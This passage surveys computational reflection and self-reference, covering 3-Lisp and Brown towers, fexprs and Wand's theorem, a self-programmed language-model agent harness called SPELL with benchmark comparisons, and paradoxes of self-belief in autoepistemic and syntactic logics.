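Other omissions from the 3-Lisp processor program were deliberate. It does not describe how the machine handles errors, stores data structures or carries out input and output. Des Rivières and Smith point out that an account covering these would produce a different processor program and a different reflective language. A program's access to itself always depends on the theory its designers built into it.

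Smith's general notion of reflection was broader than what 3-Lisp provides, because it included an agent's reasoning about its behaviour and situation in the world. A canoeist, for example, needs to know about the rapids as well as her own intentions. A warehouse robot programmed in 3-Lisp could find out what step it had reached, but the program's environment and continuation would not include the fact that the battery was nearly flat unless the program had read the sensor and stored the result.

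### Reflection without Smith's semantics

At the 1984 conference where des Rivières and Smith presented their implementation, Daniel Friedman and Mitchell Wand offered a simpler account in "Reification: Reflection without Metaphysics". Their language, Brown, had a single processor and no tower. They treated the processor as a device with three registers, which hold the current expression, environment and continuation. *Reification* packages the contents of the registers as values that a program can use. *Reflection*, in their narrower sense, loads such values back into the registers. According to *3-lisp*, a page about Smith's code, people now usually call what he meant by reflection "reification".

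In the unpublished *Comments on a Draft of "Reification"*, based on an early summary of the paper, des Rivières (1984) argues that a single processor doesn't give programs a good enough vantage point. After the processor has handed over its state, it goes on running the program and builds up new state. When the program reinstates the old state, the processor can't keep both, so it discards the new one. Calling a continuation in Brown was therefore a one-way jump. In 3-Lisp the two states belong to different levels, so both can be kept.

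He illustrates the difference with a reflective procedure whose body is just the numeral 100, with no call to the continuation. This was an error in the first version of Brown, but in 3-Lisp it ends the level-1 processor with the result 100, and level 2 takes over.

Des Rivières also conceded that the two languages could express nearly the same things, and that Brown was easier to learn because programmers didn't have to accept an infinite tower. He judged Brown the better language for practical use. He defended 3-Lisp as a way of understanding reflection and as a guide for implementers, who could design a full tower first and then hide whatever their users didn't need.

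Four years later, Wand and Friedman acknowledged "disturbing asymmetries" in their first model. It had no principled rule for what should happen when a reifying procedure finished without reinstalling anything. A program that loaded a new state and then reified it also lost the context in which it had loaded that state. Their new version of Brown has a tower, which they describe by adding one element, the *metacontinuation*. This represents the state of the processor one level up and, through that, the state of all the levels above.

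A metacontinuation works much like a list of continuations, one for each level. Starting a new processor adds the current continuation to the front of the list, and when that processor finishes, its result goes to the first continuation on the list. The infinite tower is then a list that refers to itself:

tower(n) = the starting continuation for level n, followed by tower(n + 1)

An implementation needs to compute only as much of the list as a program uses. Earlier accounts of the tower either described one particular implementation or relied on the reader already understanding reflection, but this one uses only ordinary functions.

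An example from des Rivières shows what the tower adds. A program obtains the continuation k of the level-0 prompt and evaluates (cons (k '2) (k '3)), where CONS pairs two values. Without a tower, the first call to k permanently discards the unfinished CONS. With a tower, k prints 2 and restarts the prompt, while the unfinished CONS stays suspended at the level above. If the user exits the prompt with the value FOO, FOO becomes the value of (k '2). The program then evaluates (k '3), which prints 3 and restarts the prompt. When the user exits with BAR, the CONS produces the pair (FOO . BAR).

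Smith's side had identified a real defect involving the vantage point, and Wand and Friedman corrected it. They also showed that a tower can work without Smith's theory of designation, and even without handles, the quoted names of 2-Lisp. This was consistent with what Smith's circle had said. In his 1983 summary, des Rivières had already noted that reflection and the cleaned-up semantics were independent, and that a reflective language could be based on an ordinary Lisp. Smith himself claimed that a reflective version of an ordinary Lisp would be more complicated and harder to understand.

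His theory explains how to keep track of what the expressions at each level designate. It explains why THREE has to pass on '3 and not 3, and why CATCH needs an up arrow in line 5. Wand and Friedman's theory explains how state moves between a program and its processor. It also gives a simple test of whether the movement is correct, since a program that reifies its state and loads it back should carry on as before. A programmer can apply this test without knowing what a structure designates, so the argument for a separate theory of designation seems weaker here than it was for numerals. The processor uses the environment to look up X, so there is little doubt about which variable an entry in it concerns.

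### Later towers and self-programmed agents

Later researchers tried to make towers simpler and faster. Bawden (1988), in *Reification without Evaluation*, entirely separates evaluating expressions from producing the tower, and argues that towers could then be added to many kinds of system. Nada Amin and Tiark Rompf's *Collapsing Towers of Interpreters* (2018) addresses the slowdown caused by running one interpreter inside another. Their method turns a whole tower into a compiler that translates the user's program, in a single pass, into code without the intermediate levels.

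A recent design applies some of the same ideas to language-model agents, which are language models that work on a task over many turns and use tools such as a file reader. Ordinary software around the model, called the harness, usually decides what text the model will see on each turn. In O'Connor (2026), in *Self-Programmed Execution for Language Model Agents*, the model makes this decision by writing a program, and the harness only runs it. Each turn follows one rule:

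self-call(prefix) = eval(complete(prefix))

The model continues a given text, called the prefix, and the harness runs the completed text as a program. That program can include another self-call, which starts the next turn with a new prefix.

O'Connor wrote a Lisp dialect called SPELL for this purpose. Its `quine` form gives a program access to its own source text. The program can cut a long document out of that text, add the result of a tool call, and pass on the edited version. The harness runs the same text that the model reads, so an edit changes both what the model sees and what the harness evaluates next.

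The new text normally begins with the old program, so running it all would repeat everything the old program did, including its self-call, and the agent would be stuck in a loop. 3-Lisp didn't have this problem. SPELL solves it by having programs write each action as a quoted expression. The harness carries out only the last one in the text, so once the model adds another action, the earlier one remains only as a record of what the agent did.

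By Smith's requirements, the connection between the program's text and the agent's next turn is good, but it covers less than in 3-Lisp. O'Connor notes that the processor is a conventional one outside the program. A SPELL program can't obtain that processor's continuation, and the design represents the language model only as something that turns prompts into completions.

In tests, models with no training in SPELL learned it from instructions in the prompt. O'Connor compared SPELL with Codex CLI, a standard harness, using the same model, GPT-5.4:

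| Benchmark | Reasoning effort | SPELL | Codex CLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench (command-line tasks) | high | 40 of 80 | 43 of 80 |
| SWE-bench Lite (software repairs) | medium | 171 of 300 | 172 of 300 |
| LongBench v2 (questions on long texts) | medium | 61.0% | 67.5% |
| AppWorld (use of apps) | medium | 42.1% | 63.2% |

On Terminal-Bench, Codex CLI cost about twice as much as SPELL at high effort. At medium effort, it processed 51 million tokens (the units of text that models read and write), while SPELL processed 7 million. O'Connor attributes SPELL's saving at least partly to programs that removed old material from their own text. The comparison may be unfair to SPELL, because GPT-5.4's training probably suited Codex CLI, but it doesn't show that controlling its own program makes an agent more capable.

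The models also made little use of their freedom, mostly writing programs that imitated a standard harness, with one self-call per turn. When O'Connor gave them games that required more elaborate programs, GPT-5.4 succeeded in all eight attempts to run a sealed-bid auction among copies of itself, but in only four of eight attempts to pass a sentence along a chain of copies that each rephrased it. In a harder version where the copies worked in parallel, GPT-5.4 succeeded in 9 of 24 trials and the newer GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded in 22.

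## What inspecting code does to sameness of meaning

In most programs, a programmer can replace (+ 1 2) with 3 and change nothing except the running time. In 3-Lisp the replacement can change the answer, because a reflective procedure receives its arguments unprocessed, and (+ 1 2) is a list while 3 is a numeral.

Computer scientists express the ordinary rule in terms of *contextual equivalence*. A context, written C[ ], is a program with a gap in it, and C[M] is the program we get by putting the fragment M in the gap. Two fragments M and N are contextually equivalent if

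for every context C[ ], C[M] halts exactly when C[N] halts.

Checking whether programs halt is enough to detect differences in their results. If some context returned 3 with one fragment and 4 with the other, we could extend it to run forever whenever the result is 4. *Equivalence in functional languages with effects* traces such definitions to work by Morris in 1968 and Plotkin in 1975, both on the lambda calculus.

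The definition ignores speed, so two sorting programs that always give the same output are equivalent even if one takes a thousand times longer. Kavvos points out that other purposes need finer equivalence relations. Complexity theorists also count the resources a program uses, and some computer viruses respond to the exact pattern of code in a file, whatever that code does.

### Separating (+ 1 2) from 3

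Lisps of the 1960s and 1970s let users define operators that received their arguments unevaluated. Lisp programmers called these operators *fexprs*. A reflective procedure in 3-Lisp is a fexpr that also receives the environment and continuation. Here is one, written in the same way as Smith's THREE:

`(define LITERAL (lambda reflect [[arg] env k] (if (numeral arg) (k '1) (k '0))))`

(LITERAL 3) returns 1 and (LITERAL (+ 1 2)) returns 0. A context that applies LITERAL to the fragment in the gap and runs forever if the result is 0 therefore distinguishes 3 from (+ 1 2).

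Quotation alone can distinguish expressions with the same meaning if one can be swapped for the other inside the quotation. In 2-Lisp, 3 and (+ 1 2) both stand for the number three, but (NUMERAL '3) returns $T and (NUMERAL '(+ 1 2)) returns $F. A reader can see the quote mark in the program's text, but can't tell from the text of (LITERAL (+ 1 2)) that LITERAL will receive the sum unevaluated.

### Wand's theorem

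In *The Theory of Fexprs is Trivial*, Mitchell Wand (1998) showed that almost no equivalences survive when a simple reflective facility is added to the lambda calculus. He proved that two terms are then contextually equivalent if and only if they are *alpha-congruent*, meaning identical up to the names of their bound variables. So λx.x is still equivalent to λy.y, but not to terms that compute the same function but differ in more than variable names.

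Kavvos restates the system with two new operators and a rule for each:

eval ⌜M⌝ → M
(fexpr V) M → V ⌜M⌝

Here ⌜M⌝ is the code of M, data from which a program can recover M's structure. The second rule passes the procedure V the code of its argument instead of the argument's value.

Everything in the lambda calculus is a function, so the code has to be one too. In the encoding Wand used, ⌜M⌝ takes three procedures, a, b and c, and calls the one that matches M's form:

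| Form of M | What ⌜M⌝ does with a, b and c |
|---|---|
| a variable, x | calls a on x |
| an application, P Q | calls b on ⌜P⌝ and ⌜Q⌝ |
| a function, λx.P | calls c on λx.⌜P⌝ |

(The full encoding also needs cases for eval and fexpr.)

Let M be (λx.x)(λy.y) and let N be λy.y. M turns into N in one step, so no context in the ordinary lambda calculus separates them. To separate them here, we need a procedure STOP that takes two arguments and returns λz.z, and a procedure LOOP that takes one argument and runs forever. The context is

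C[ ] = (fexpr (λs. s STOP STOP LOOP)) [ ]

1. With M in the gap, the fexpr rule passes ⌜M⌝ to the procedure in brackets, which gives ⌜M⌝ STOP STOP LOOP.
2. M is an application, so ⌜M⌝ calls the second of the three procedures. This is STOP, which returns λz.z, and the program halts.
3. With N in the gap, the same steps give ⌜N⌝ STOP STOP LOOP.
4. N is a function, so ⌜N⌝ calls the third procedure. This is LOOP, and the program never halts.

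A context can separate other pairs by working down through their codes until it reaches a difference. For example, λx.λy.x and λx.λy.y differ only in the last variable. The code of a function λx.P contains λx.⌜P⌝, so the context can supply one marker for x and another for y, then check which one appears at the end. Variable names make no difference, because the codes of alpha-congruent terms such as λx.x and λy.y are also alpha-congruent. Renaming bound variables is therefore the only equivalence that remains.

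### What optimisers and proofs lose

An optimising compiler relies on equations that hold in every context. It can turn (+ 1 2) into 3, or move a calculation out of a loop, without studying the rest of the program. Correctness proofs use the same equations, so that a result about one procedure still holds inside a larger program. By Wand's theorem, the only such equations in a language with this kind of code inspection are those that rename bound variables.

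The compiler can still make a replacement if it has enough information about the program. In (F (+ 1 2)), it can replace (+ 1 2) with 3 if F is certain to be an ordinary procedure. But F may be a variable whose binding isn't set until the program runs. According to Shutt's *Fexprs as the basis of Lisp function application* (2010), such difficulties led the Lisp community to abandon fexprs around 1980 in favour of macros, which rewrite a program's text before it runs. Some programmers still hope to combine fexprs with compilation, and the Racket documentation describes Fexpress, a proof of concept for doing so.

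Nor can a designer keep the equations by letting them apply inside quotations. Shutt shows that this makes everything equal, and a version of his argument works in arithmetic:

1. Since both products are zero, (* 5 0) = (* 7 0).
2. If equations apply inside quotations, '(* 5 0) = '(* 7 0).
3. Taking the second element of each list gives '5 = '7.
4. Evaluating what each side names gives 5 = 7.

If equations never apply inside quotations, and any operator might quote its argument, a compiler can't safely apply them to any argument. This second policy therefore treats too few expressions as equal, whereas the first treats too many as equal.

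Wand's theorem rules out useful equivalences between program fragments, but it doesn't rule out a useful semantic description of the reflective tower. Wand and Friedman had already described the tower with ordinary functions, and their description predicts what a given program will do. Kavvos, who describes the theorem as the end of the research on Smith's towers, goes too far in taking it to show that the tower has no useful semantic description. Wand made a similar distinction in the conclusion of the 1998 paper, which Shutt quotes: "we may also care just what that behavior is".

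### Shutt's explicit evaluation

John Shutt designed Kernel, a Lisp dialect in which fexprs are the basic kind of procedure. An ordinary procedure is a fexpr inside a wrapper that evaluates the arguments first. To reason about Kernel, Shutt extended the lambda calculus with a separate notation for code that the processor is evaluating. In this calculus, (+ 1 2) is only a list, while [eval (+ 1 2) e] is the evaluation of that list in the environment e.

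| Two terms | Equal in Shutt's calculus? |
|---|---|
| (+ 1 2) and 3 | no |
| [eval (+ 1 2) e] and 3 | yes, if e gives + its usual binding |
| [eval (+ 1 2) e] and [eval (+ 2 1) e] | yes, if e gives + its usual binding |

A fexpr such as LITERAL can't break the equations in the last two rows. Shutt's rules let a fexpr receive an argument only after any eval terms in it have finished, apart from those inside a stored procedure or environment. If LITERAL's argument is [eval (+ 1 2) e], it becomes 3 before LITERAL receives it. The notation also blocks the argument that 5 equals 7. The evaluations of (* 5 0) and (* 7 0) are equal because both give 0, and 0 has no second element to extract.

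Wand's model assumes that source expressions and states of a computation correspond one to one. In that model, (λx.x)(λy.y) is both source text that a fexpr can take apart and a computation about to take its next step. Shutt drops this assumption. His eval terms are states of a computation but not expressions that a programmer can write or a fexpr can inspect.

Kernel also hides the contents of environments and user-defined procedures. Two definitions of doubling, one by addition and one by multiplication, can therefore produce procedures that no Kernel program can tell apart. 3-Lisp hides less, because (BODY ↑DOUBLE) gives a program the text of the definition.

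Shutt accepts Wand's result for everything a fexpr can take apart, including all of Kernel's source code. He thinks Wand's paper would have caused less confusion with "reflection" in its title instead of "fexprs". Wand concluded that non-trivial theories require "weaker reflection principles", and Kernel might seem to be an example. Shutt thinks that depends on whether one sees Kernel's hidden objects as a limit on fexprs or as an addition to the language.

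His reply convincingly defends reasoning about fexprs, but it only partly solves the problem for a compiler. Given (F (+ 1 2)), the compiler still has to determine whether F evaluates its argument. If F does, the compiler can rewrite the argument as an eval term and use the equations. If the compiler can't tell, it must leave the sum unchanged.

### Code as a separate type

Kavvos uses types to settle this before the program runs. For any type A, such as number, □A is the type of code that computes a value of type A. The expressions (+ 1 2) and 3 both have type number. box (+ 1 2) and box 3 both have type □number, and a procedure that accepts this type can inspect them and return different answers.

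Three operations on code cause no trouble:

- running it, which leads from □A to A;
- applying the code of a function to the code of an argument, which leads from □(A → B) and □A to □B;
- quoting code that is already quoted, which leads from □A to □□A.

These have the same form as three axioms of *modal logic*, the logic of necessity and possibility, where □A means that A is necessary. Kavvos takes the basic system from Rowan Davies and Frank Pfenning.

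The system has no general operation from A to □A, because you can't tell from a value which code produced it. If the variable x has the value 3, its code might have been 3, (+ 1 2) or something longer. A programmer therefore can't write box x for an ordinary variable x. Only variables that stand for code are allowed inside a box.

Kavvos uses an argument from Henk Barendregt to show that an ordinary lambda-calculus function could not do this quoting. Let I be the identity function. Then I I and I are equal, so a function Q that returned the code of its argument would have to return equal results for both. But their codes are different normal forms, which the lambda calculus never equates. Wand's system avoids this contradiction by making quotation an operator with its own rule, but it loses the equivalences. Kavvos keeps I I equal to I and doesn't allow Q.

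The same restriction still permits a program to use its own code. Ordinary recursion takes a function f from A to A and finds a u such that u = f(u), so f can use only the value of u. Kleene's second recursion theorem provides a stronger kind, which Kavvos calls *intensional recursion*. For any f from □A to A, there is a u of type A such that

u = f(⌜u⌝)

Write app for the second of the three operations and quote for the third. The construction is

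W = λx. f(app x (quote x))
u = W ⌜W⌝

Running u gives f(app ⌜W⌝ ⌜⌜W⌝⌝). The app operation joins the two codes into ⌜W ⌜W⌝⌝, which is the code of u, so the result is f(⌜u⌝). Every step builds code from code, and none recovers code from a value.

The self-counting Lisp program that returned 2 is an example, with LENGTH as f. As a number, u equals 2. If we could replace u with 2 inside the quoted code, u would also equal LENGTH(⌜2⌝), but the numeral 2 is not a list of two elements. A program that refers to its own text therefore needs the boundary between code and value as much as a fexpr does.

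In logic, where □A means that A is provable, *Löb's rule* lets us infer A from □A → A. In programming, running code is an operation from □A to A for every type A, so we can apply the rule to it and get u = eval ⌜u⌝, a program that runs itself forever. If types were propositions and programs were proofs, this would prove every proposition. Kavvos claims that the system is consistent in a different sense, which is that it never equates 5 with 7. This claim rests on *confluence*, which means that different orders of calculation can always reach a common result.

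Typed languages can offer this kind of inspection in practice. *A reflective functional language for hardware design and theorem proving* describes reFLect, a typed language whose programs can build and take apart reFLect expressions. The design of reFLect drew on experience with an earlier language, FL, in large verification projects at Intel.

### The same number under different descriptions

In Smith's terms, (+ 1 2) and 3 both designate the number three, whether or not the language has fexprs. Their quotations, '(+ 1 2) and '3, designate two different structures. The context (NUMERAL '…) tests those structures, so it gives different results for each. On this view, Wand's contexts distinguish (+ 1 2) from 3 by testing the expressions instead of the number they designate.

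This preserves sameness of designation, but a compiler needs expressions that are interchangeable. Even without fexprs, two expressions can designate the same thing without being interchangeable, because one may have a side effect such as printing. Smith's Σ records side effects, but it doesn't make (+ 1 2) safe to replace in the argument of an unknown operator.

Fexprs also create a problem for designation. Smith rejected a definition of Lisp's EQ under which the designations of its arguments no longer helped to determine the designation of the whole. LITERAL works the same way. (LITERAL 3) designates the number one and (LITERAL (+ 1 2)) designates zero, although the arguments designate the same number. A theorist can reply that LITERAL is about its argument's structure, as if the argument were quoted. That restores a rule for what the whole expression designates, but applying the rule requires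 knowing that LITERAL is reflective. In (F (+ 1 2)), whether F is reflective may depend on a binding that F receives only when the program runs.

So designation mostly changes the question from whether two fragments mean the same to whether a given position uses a fragment or mentions it. Shutt's eval terms and Kavvos's boxes both mark that difference, and neither needs a theory of what numerals stand for. Smith's theory explains why the difference belongs where they mark it. Without that theory, we could still record that LITERAL returns 1 for one argument and 0 for the other, but we would have no reason to say that the two arguments stood for the same number.

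## What a reasoner can consistently believe about its own beliefs

The difference between using an expression and mentioning it also matters when a reasoner describes its own beliefs. Let P be the sentence "Crate 12 is on the truck". Logicians can write "I believe that crate 12 is on the truck" in two ways. They can put an *operator*, L, in front of P to get LP. An operator turns a sentence into a longer sentence, as "not" does. Or they can apply a *predicate*, B, to the sentence's name, ⌜P⌝, to get B(⌜P⌝). LP uses P, while B(⌜P⌝) mentions it. Some principles about belief are consistent when written with an operator but contradictory when written with a predicate.

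### Belief as an operator

Moore (1985), in *Semantical Considerations On Nonmonotonic Logic*, asked what an ideally rational reasoner would believe if it started from certain premises and could reflect on its own beliefs. His answer, *autoepistemic logic*, adds the operator L to propositional logic, where ¬ means "not" and → means "if … then".

Moore began with three conditions that the philosopher Robert Stalnaker had proposed for the set T of everything such a reasoner believes:

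- T contains every logical consequence of its members.
- If P is in T, then LP is in T.
- If P is not in T, then ¬LP is in T.

Stalnaker called such a state of belief stable because the reasoner has no further conclusions to draw. If T is also consistent, the reasoner's reports about itself are never wrong. For example, if T contained LP but not P, the third condition would put ¬LP in T as well, and T would contradict itself.

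The conditions don't stop a reasoner from believing things for no reason. Moore therefore also required every belief to follow from the reasoner's premises, A, together with accurate reports of what it believes. A set that meets all these requirements is a *stable expansion* of A:

T = the logical consequences of A, plus LP for each P in T, plus ¬LP for each P not in T

Since T appears on both sides of the definition, we can't use it to construct T directly. We have to guess a set of beliefs and check whether the definition gives back the same set. For the three premises below, it is enough to try the case where the reasoner believes P and the case where it doesn't.

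| Premise | If the reasoner believes P | If the reasoner does not believe P | Stable expansions |
|---|---|---|---|
| P → LP | It adds LP, but nothing supports P | It adds ¬LP, which gives ¬P | One, which contains ¬P |
| LP → P | It adds LP, which gives P | It adds ¬LP, and nothing gives P | Two, one with P and one without |
| ¬LP → P | It adds LP, but nothing supports P | It adds ¬LP, which gives P | None |

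Moore's example of the premise P → LP is "If I had an older brother, I would know about it". He doesn't believe that he has one, so he concludes that he has none. If he then finds a birth certificate that proves otherwise, P becomes a premise, and the new expansion contains P and LP but not ¬P. Logicians call this kind of reasoning *nonmonotonic* because a new premise can remove an old conclusion, which never happens in ordinary logic.

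Moore explained the change by comparing L with "I" and "now". L refers to the whole set of beliefs in which it occurs, so adding a premise changes what it refers to. The original inference was still valid, but its premise was false at the time, because he had a brother and didn't believe it.

A self-fulfilling belief has the form LP → P, where LP means "I believe P". An example is "If I believe that I will sleep well tonight, I will". Two reasoners can start from this premise, reflect perfectly and report their beliefs accurately, even though one expects to sleep well and the other doesn't, so accurate self-reports don't determine what a reasoner ought to believe.

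Believing P is a bad reason to believe P when P is about something like the location of crate 12, though it may be harmless when P is about falling asleep. Moore showed that a reasoner can justify any belief if it takes LP → P ("if I believe P, then P") as a premise for every sentence P. Yet every stable set contains all these sentences. If the reasoner believes P, LP → P follows from P, and if it doesn't, LP → P follows from ¬LP. The sentences cause trouble only as premises, because they can then support a belief that has no other support.

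Some researchers would rule out the self-supporting expansion. In an earlier logic by Drew McDermott, a reasoner may believe P only if it can derive P without relying on LP. Denecker, Marek and Truszczyński argue in *Reiter's Default Logic Is a Logic of Autoepistemic Reasoning* that Raymond Reiter's 1980 default logic fits Moore's intuitions better than Moore's own system does. In Reiter's logic, a rule that infers P from P never applies, so only the expansion without P remains.

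The premise ¬LP → P causes more trouble. Suppose Ann has promised, "If you don't expect me tomorrow, I'll come". A reasoner that notices it doesn't expect her can deduce that she is coming. Once it expects her, her promise gives it no reason to. A program that stored each of its self-reports and updated its conclusions might alternate forever between expecting her and not expecting her. The premise may well be true, since Ann may keep her promise, but no set of beliefs can include everything the reasoner could work out while leaving out everything it has no grounds to believe.

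A reasoner can also have two expansions without any belief supporting itself. From the premises ¬LP → Q and ¬LQ → P, it will believe either P or Q, each because it doesn't believe the other. In a standard example, Richard Nixon is both a Republican and a Quaker, and the rules are that Republicans are hawks and Quakers are doves, unless there is evidence to the contrary. Default logic then allows two sets of beliefs, one in which Nixon is a hawk and one in which he is a dove. Denecker and his co-authors think it more rational to apply neither rule, since at least one of them must be wrong about Nixon. An observer who accepted only what the two sets share would still conclude that he was a hawk or a dove, though he might have been neither.

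### How much self-knowledge to assume

Moore intended his logic as a standard that reasoners approach as their time and memory increase, though no real machine could fully meet it. *Knowledge Representation and Natural-Language Semantics* (Moore, Croft and colleagues, 1985) describes a way to make the search for expansions finite. A possible world here is an assignment of true or false to every basic sentence. Each consistent stable set of beliefs corresponds to a set of worlds that the reasoner has not ruled out, and the reasoner believes whatever is true in all of them. The number of non-empty sets of worlds to try grows from three with one basic sentence to more than four billion with five.

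The first nonmonotonic logic, which McDermott and Jon Doyle developed before autoepistemic logic, did not require a reasoner that believes P to also believe LP. Its reasoners always knew when they did not believe something, but might not know when they did. They could consistently accept both P and ¬LP, as in "It is raining, and I don't believe that it is raining". Philosophers call the oddity of such statements Moore's paradox, after the philosopher G. E. Moore, not the Moore who developed autoepistemic logic. In autoepistemic logic, no consistent expansion contains both P and ¬LP.

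David Israel, who worked on the same project as Robert Moore, proposed an intermediate requirement. His reasoners need not notice everything they believe, but if they believe P, they never believe that they don't believe P. This seems a more realistic demand on a person or a program with limited time.

Israel also objected to reasoners that believe, for each of their beliefs, that if they hold it, it is true. He cited the paradox of the preface, in which an author stands by every sentence in a book but admits that the book must contain a mistake. Moore can reply that LP → P follows trivially from P for each sentence the author accepts, but the admission is about all the author's beliefs at once, and L can apply to only one sentence at a time.

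### Belief as a predicate

A belief predicate B can express the admission in the preface as "there is an x such that B(x) and x is not true", because the variable x can stand for any sentence. A warehouse robot could likewise hold the rule "Recheck everything I believe on the evidence of camera 2" without listing those beliefs. *Syntactical treatments of propositional attitudes* (Morreau and Kraus, 1998) notes that treating belief as a predicate attracts researchers in artificial intelligence.

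Donald Perlis gives another use for it in a 1985 paper that Bartlett reprints. To express "There is someone whom John believes to be President", he lets x stand for a name and joins it to other words to form the sentence that John believes. The same method yields general rules, such as "If John knows a conditional and knows its first part, he knows its second part".

Treating belief as a predicate also allows self-reference, because the diagonal lemma gives a self-referring sentence for any predicate in a theory with enough arithmetic. Autoepistemic logic has no such sentences. Moore proved that the sentences in a stable set that don't contain the belief operator L determine all the rest, so a reasoner's beliefs about the world determine its beliefs about itself. He pointed out that this fails once a predicate can apply to a name of the sentence in which it occurs. For example, a reasoner's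 beliefs about the world don't determine whether it believes "I believe this sentence".

### Montague's contradiction

In 1963 the logician Richard Montague showed how little it takes to turn such a sentence into a contradiction. Let K(⌜A⌝) mean that the reasoner knows the sentence A, and take a theory about the reasoner that includes ordinary arithmetic and two further principles:

- **Truth:** K(⌜A⌝) → A, for every sentence A.
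- **Necessitation:** if the theory proves A, it also proves K(⌜A⌝).

Both look reasonable. Nobody can know something false, and an ideal reasoner that accepts the theory should be able to follow its proofs. The derivation, as Ghari (2014) sets it out in *A Note on Fixed Points in Justification Logics and the Surprise Test Paradox*, takes seven lines:

1. D ↔ ¬K(⌜D⌝). The diagonal lemma provides this sentence D, which amounts to "The reasoner does not know this sentence".
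2. K(⌜D⌝) → D, by Truth.
3. K(⌜D⌝) → ¬K(⌜D⌝), because line 2 leads from K(⌜D⌝) to D and line 1 leads from D to ¬K(⌜D⌝).
4. ¬K(⌜D⌝), because line 3 shows that K(⌜D⌝) implies its own negation.
5. D, from lines 1 and 4.
6. K(⌜D⌝), by applying Necessitation to line 5.
7. Lines 4 and 6 contradict each other.

Line 5 is acceptable, since D is only a truth that the reasoner doesn't know. The problem arises when we apply Necessitation, which implies that the reasoner knows D because D has just been proved.

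Line 1 also implies ¬K(⌜D⌝) → D, which has the same form as Ann's promise, with knowledge in place of belief. In autoepistemic logic, a reasoner faces the problem raised by Ann's promise only if someone gives it such a premise, but when knowledge is expressed as a predicate, the premise follows from arithmetic.

Montague concluded that if necessity is treated as a predicate, "virtually all of modal logic, even the weak system S1, is to be sacrificed" (quoted in Alexander 2012, *The Rule of Global Necessitation*).

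### The Knower

Montague and David Kaplan had published a related paradox, the Knower, in 1960. It is based on the surprise examination, in which a teacher announces a test tomorrow that the students can't know about beforehand. If we remove the test and keep the self-reference, we get something like "You know that this statement is false", a sentence S for which S ↔ K(⌜¬S⌝).

The argument keeps Truth but replaces Necessitation with the assumptions that the reasoner knows each instance of Truth and knows whatever follows in arithmetic from something it knows.

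1. By Truth, K(⌜¬S⌝) → ¬S.
2. If S were true, K(⌜¬S⌝) would be true as well, and then line 1 would give ¬S. So ¬S.
3. The reasoner knows line 1, and the rest of the argument for ¬S needs only arithmetic. So the reasoner knows ¬S, which means K(⌜¬S⌝).
4. K(⌜¬S⌝) is equivalent to S, so S is true, which contradicts line 2.

Gorbow (2023), in *A genuinely untyped solution to the knower paradoxes*, observes that applying Necessitation once to Truth gives the assumption that the reasoner knows Truth. The Knower therefore needs weaker assumptions about which proofs the reasoner can follow, but it needs the extra assumption about drawing consequences. It also shows that the reasoner's knowledge that whatever it knows is true is a source of the contradiction.

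### Belief without truth

Richmond Thomason showed in 1980 that the paradox still arises if we drop Truth, since beliefs can be false, and require only that beliefs be consistent. *A theorem concerning syntactical treatments of nonidealized belief* (2001) summarises his result. If a reasoner believes everything that follows from its beliefs, and its beliefs meet certain other plausible conditions, it cannot have consistent beliefs and also believe Robinson's arithmetic. That theory is very weak, but it is strong enough for the diagonal lemma.

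Ghari states a version with four conditions. The reasoner believes whatever the theory proves. It believes B if it believes both A and A → B. If it believes A, it believes that it believes A. And it never believes both A and ¬A. A contradiction follows from the sentence D ↔ ¬B(⌜D⌝), or "I do not believe this sentence":

1. Suppose the reasoner believes D. Then it also believes that it believes D.
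2. The theory proves D ↔ ¬B(⌜D⌝), so the reasoner believes this equivalence too. From the equivalence and its belief that it believes D, it concludes ¬D.
3. It would then believe both D and ¬D, which the last condition forbids. So it doesn't believe D.
4. But D is equivalent to the claim that it doesn't believe D, so the theory has now proved D.
5. The reasoner believes whatever the theory proves, so it believes D, which contradicts line 3.

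The contradiction arises even if the reasoner is wrong about every crate in the warehouse, because it comes from the reasoner's consistency, deductive ability and awareness of its own beliefs. Moore's ideal reasoner has all three, so we can't simply replace the belief operator in autoepistemic logic with a predicate.

### Ways out

Each way of avoiding Montague's contradiction blocks at least one line of the derivation, and each has a price.

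| Approach | Line that fails | What the reasoner gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Operators only | 1 | General statements about its own knowledge |
| Restricted axioms | 2 and 6 | Principles that cover every sentence it can state |
| Typed predicates | 2 and 6 | A single notion of knowledge |
| Perlis's truth predicate | 6 | Knowledge of everything it can prove |
| Separate truth predicate in an untyped theory | 2 | The step from K(⌜A⌝) to A for every A |
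| Unknown truthfulness | 6 | Knowledge that whatever it knows is true |

#### Operators only

Alexander points out that we can construct a simple model for an operator K by letting KA be true exactly when A is. This works because A is always shorter than KA, so we can settle A's truth value first. Truth and the other usual principles all hold in this model, so they are consistent. We cannot interpret a predicate this way, because D would have to be true exactly when it was not true.

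The operator treatment is safe because its language cannot express self-referring sentences. Ghari shows that adding them to a modal logic with the axiom KA → A makes it inconsistent, by the same seven-line proof. Perlis (1988), in *Languages with Self-Reference II*, argues that modal logics are no safer than predicate treatments once both have the same kind of self-reference.

Parent (2016), in *A new modal liar*, derives a contradiction from a proposition q that amounts to "This very proposition is not necessary", and concludes that the standard consistency proofs for modal logics show little. This conclusion is too strong, because Parent adds the definition of q as a premise, and the logics in question prove that no formula can satisfy it. His argument does show that representing belief with an operator does not prevent contradictions if a designer later adds a way for sentences to refer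 to themselves.

#### Restricted axioms and typed predicates

In 1986, Jim des Rivières, who had helped implement 3-Lisp, and Hector Levesque proposed keeping the predicate but asserting the principles about knowledge only for sentences translated from formulas of the operator language. In these sentences, the predicate always applies to the quotation of a particular sentence. D is not one of them, because it refers to itself through a calculation on Gödel numbers. The reasoner can still state D, but neither Truth nor Necessitation applies to it.

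As a result, the reasoner gets back exactly the principles it had with an operator. It can also state generalisations about its knowledge, which were the reason for wanting a predicate, but the principles don't cover those generalisations.

Typed knowledge predicates follow Tarski's hierarchy of languages. K₀ applies to sentences about the world, K₁ to sentences that may also contain K₀, and so on. The sentence "I do not know₀ this sentence" contains K₀, so the principles for K₀ don't apply to it. If the reasoner knows₀ only sentences about the world, the sentence is true, and the reasoner can know₁ it without contradiction.

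Perlis objected that in a hierarchy of truth predicates, nobody can state that a sentence is untrue at every level. The same applies to knowledge. A robot could report that it doesn't know₀ where a crate is, or that it doesn't know₁, but it could not report in one sentence that it doesn't know at any level. Doyle had rejected a hierarchy in his problem solvers for a similar reason.

#### Perlis's truth predicate

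Perlis wanted a single truth predicate, True, that applied to every sentence of its own language. Since True("A") ↔ A can't hold for every A, he changed the right-hand side:

True("A") ↔ A*

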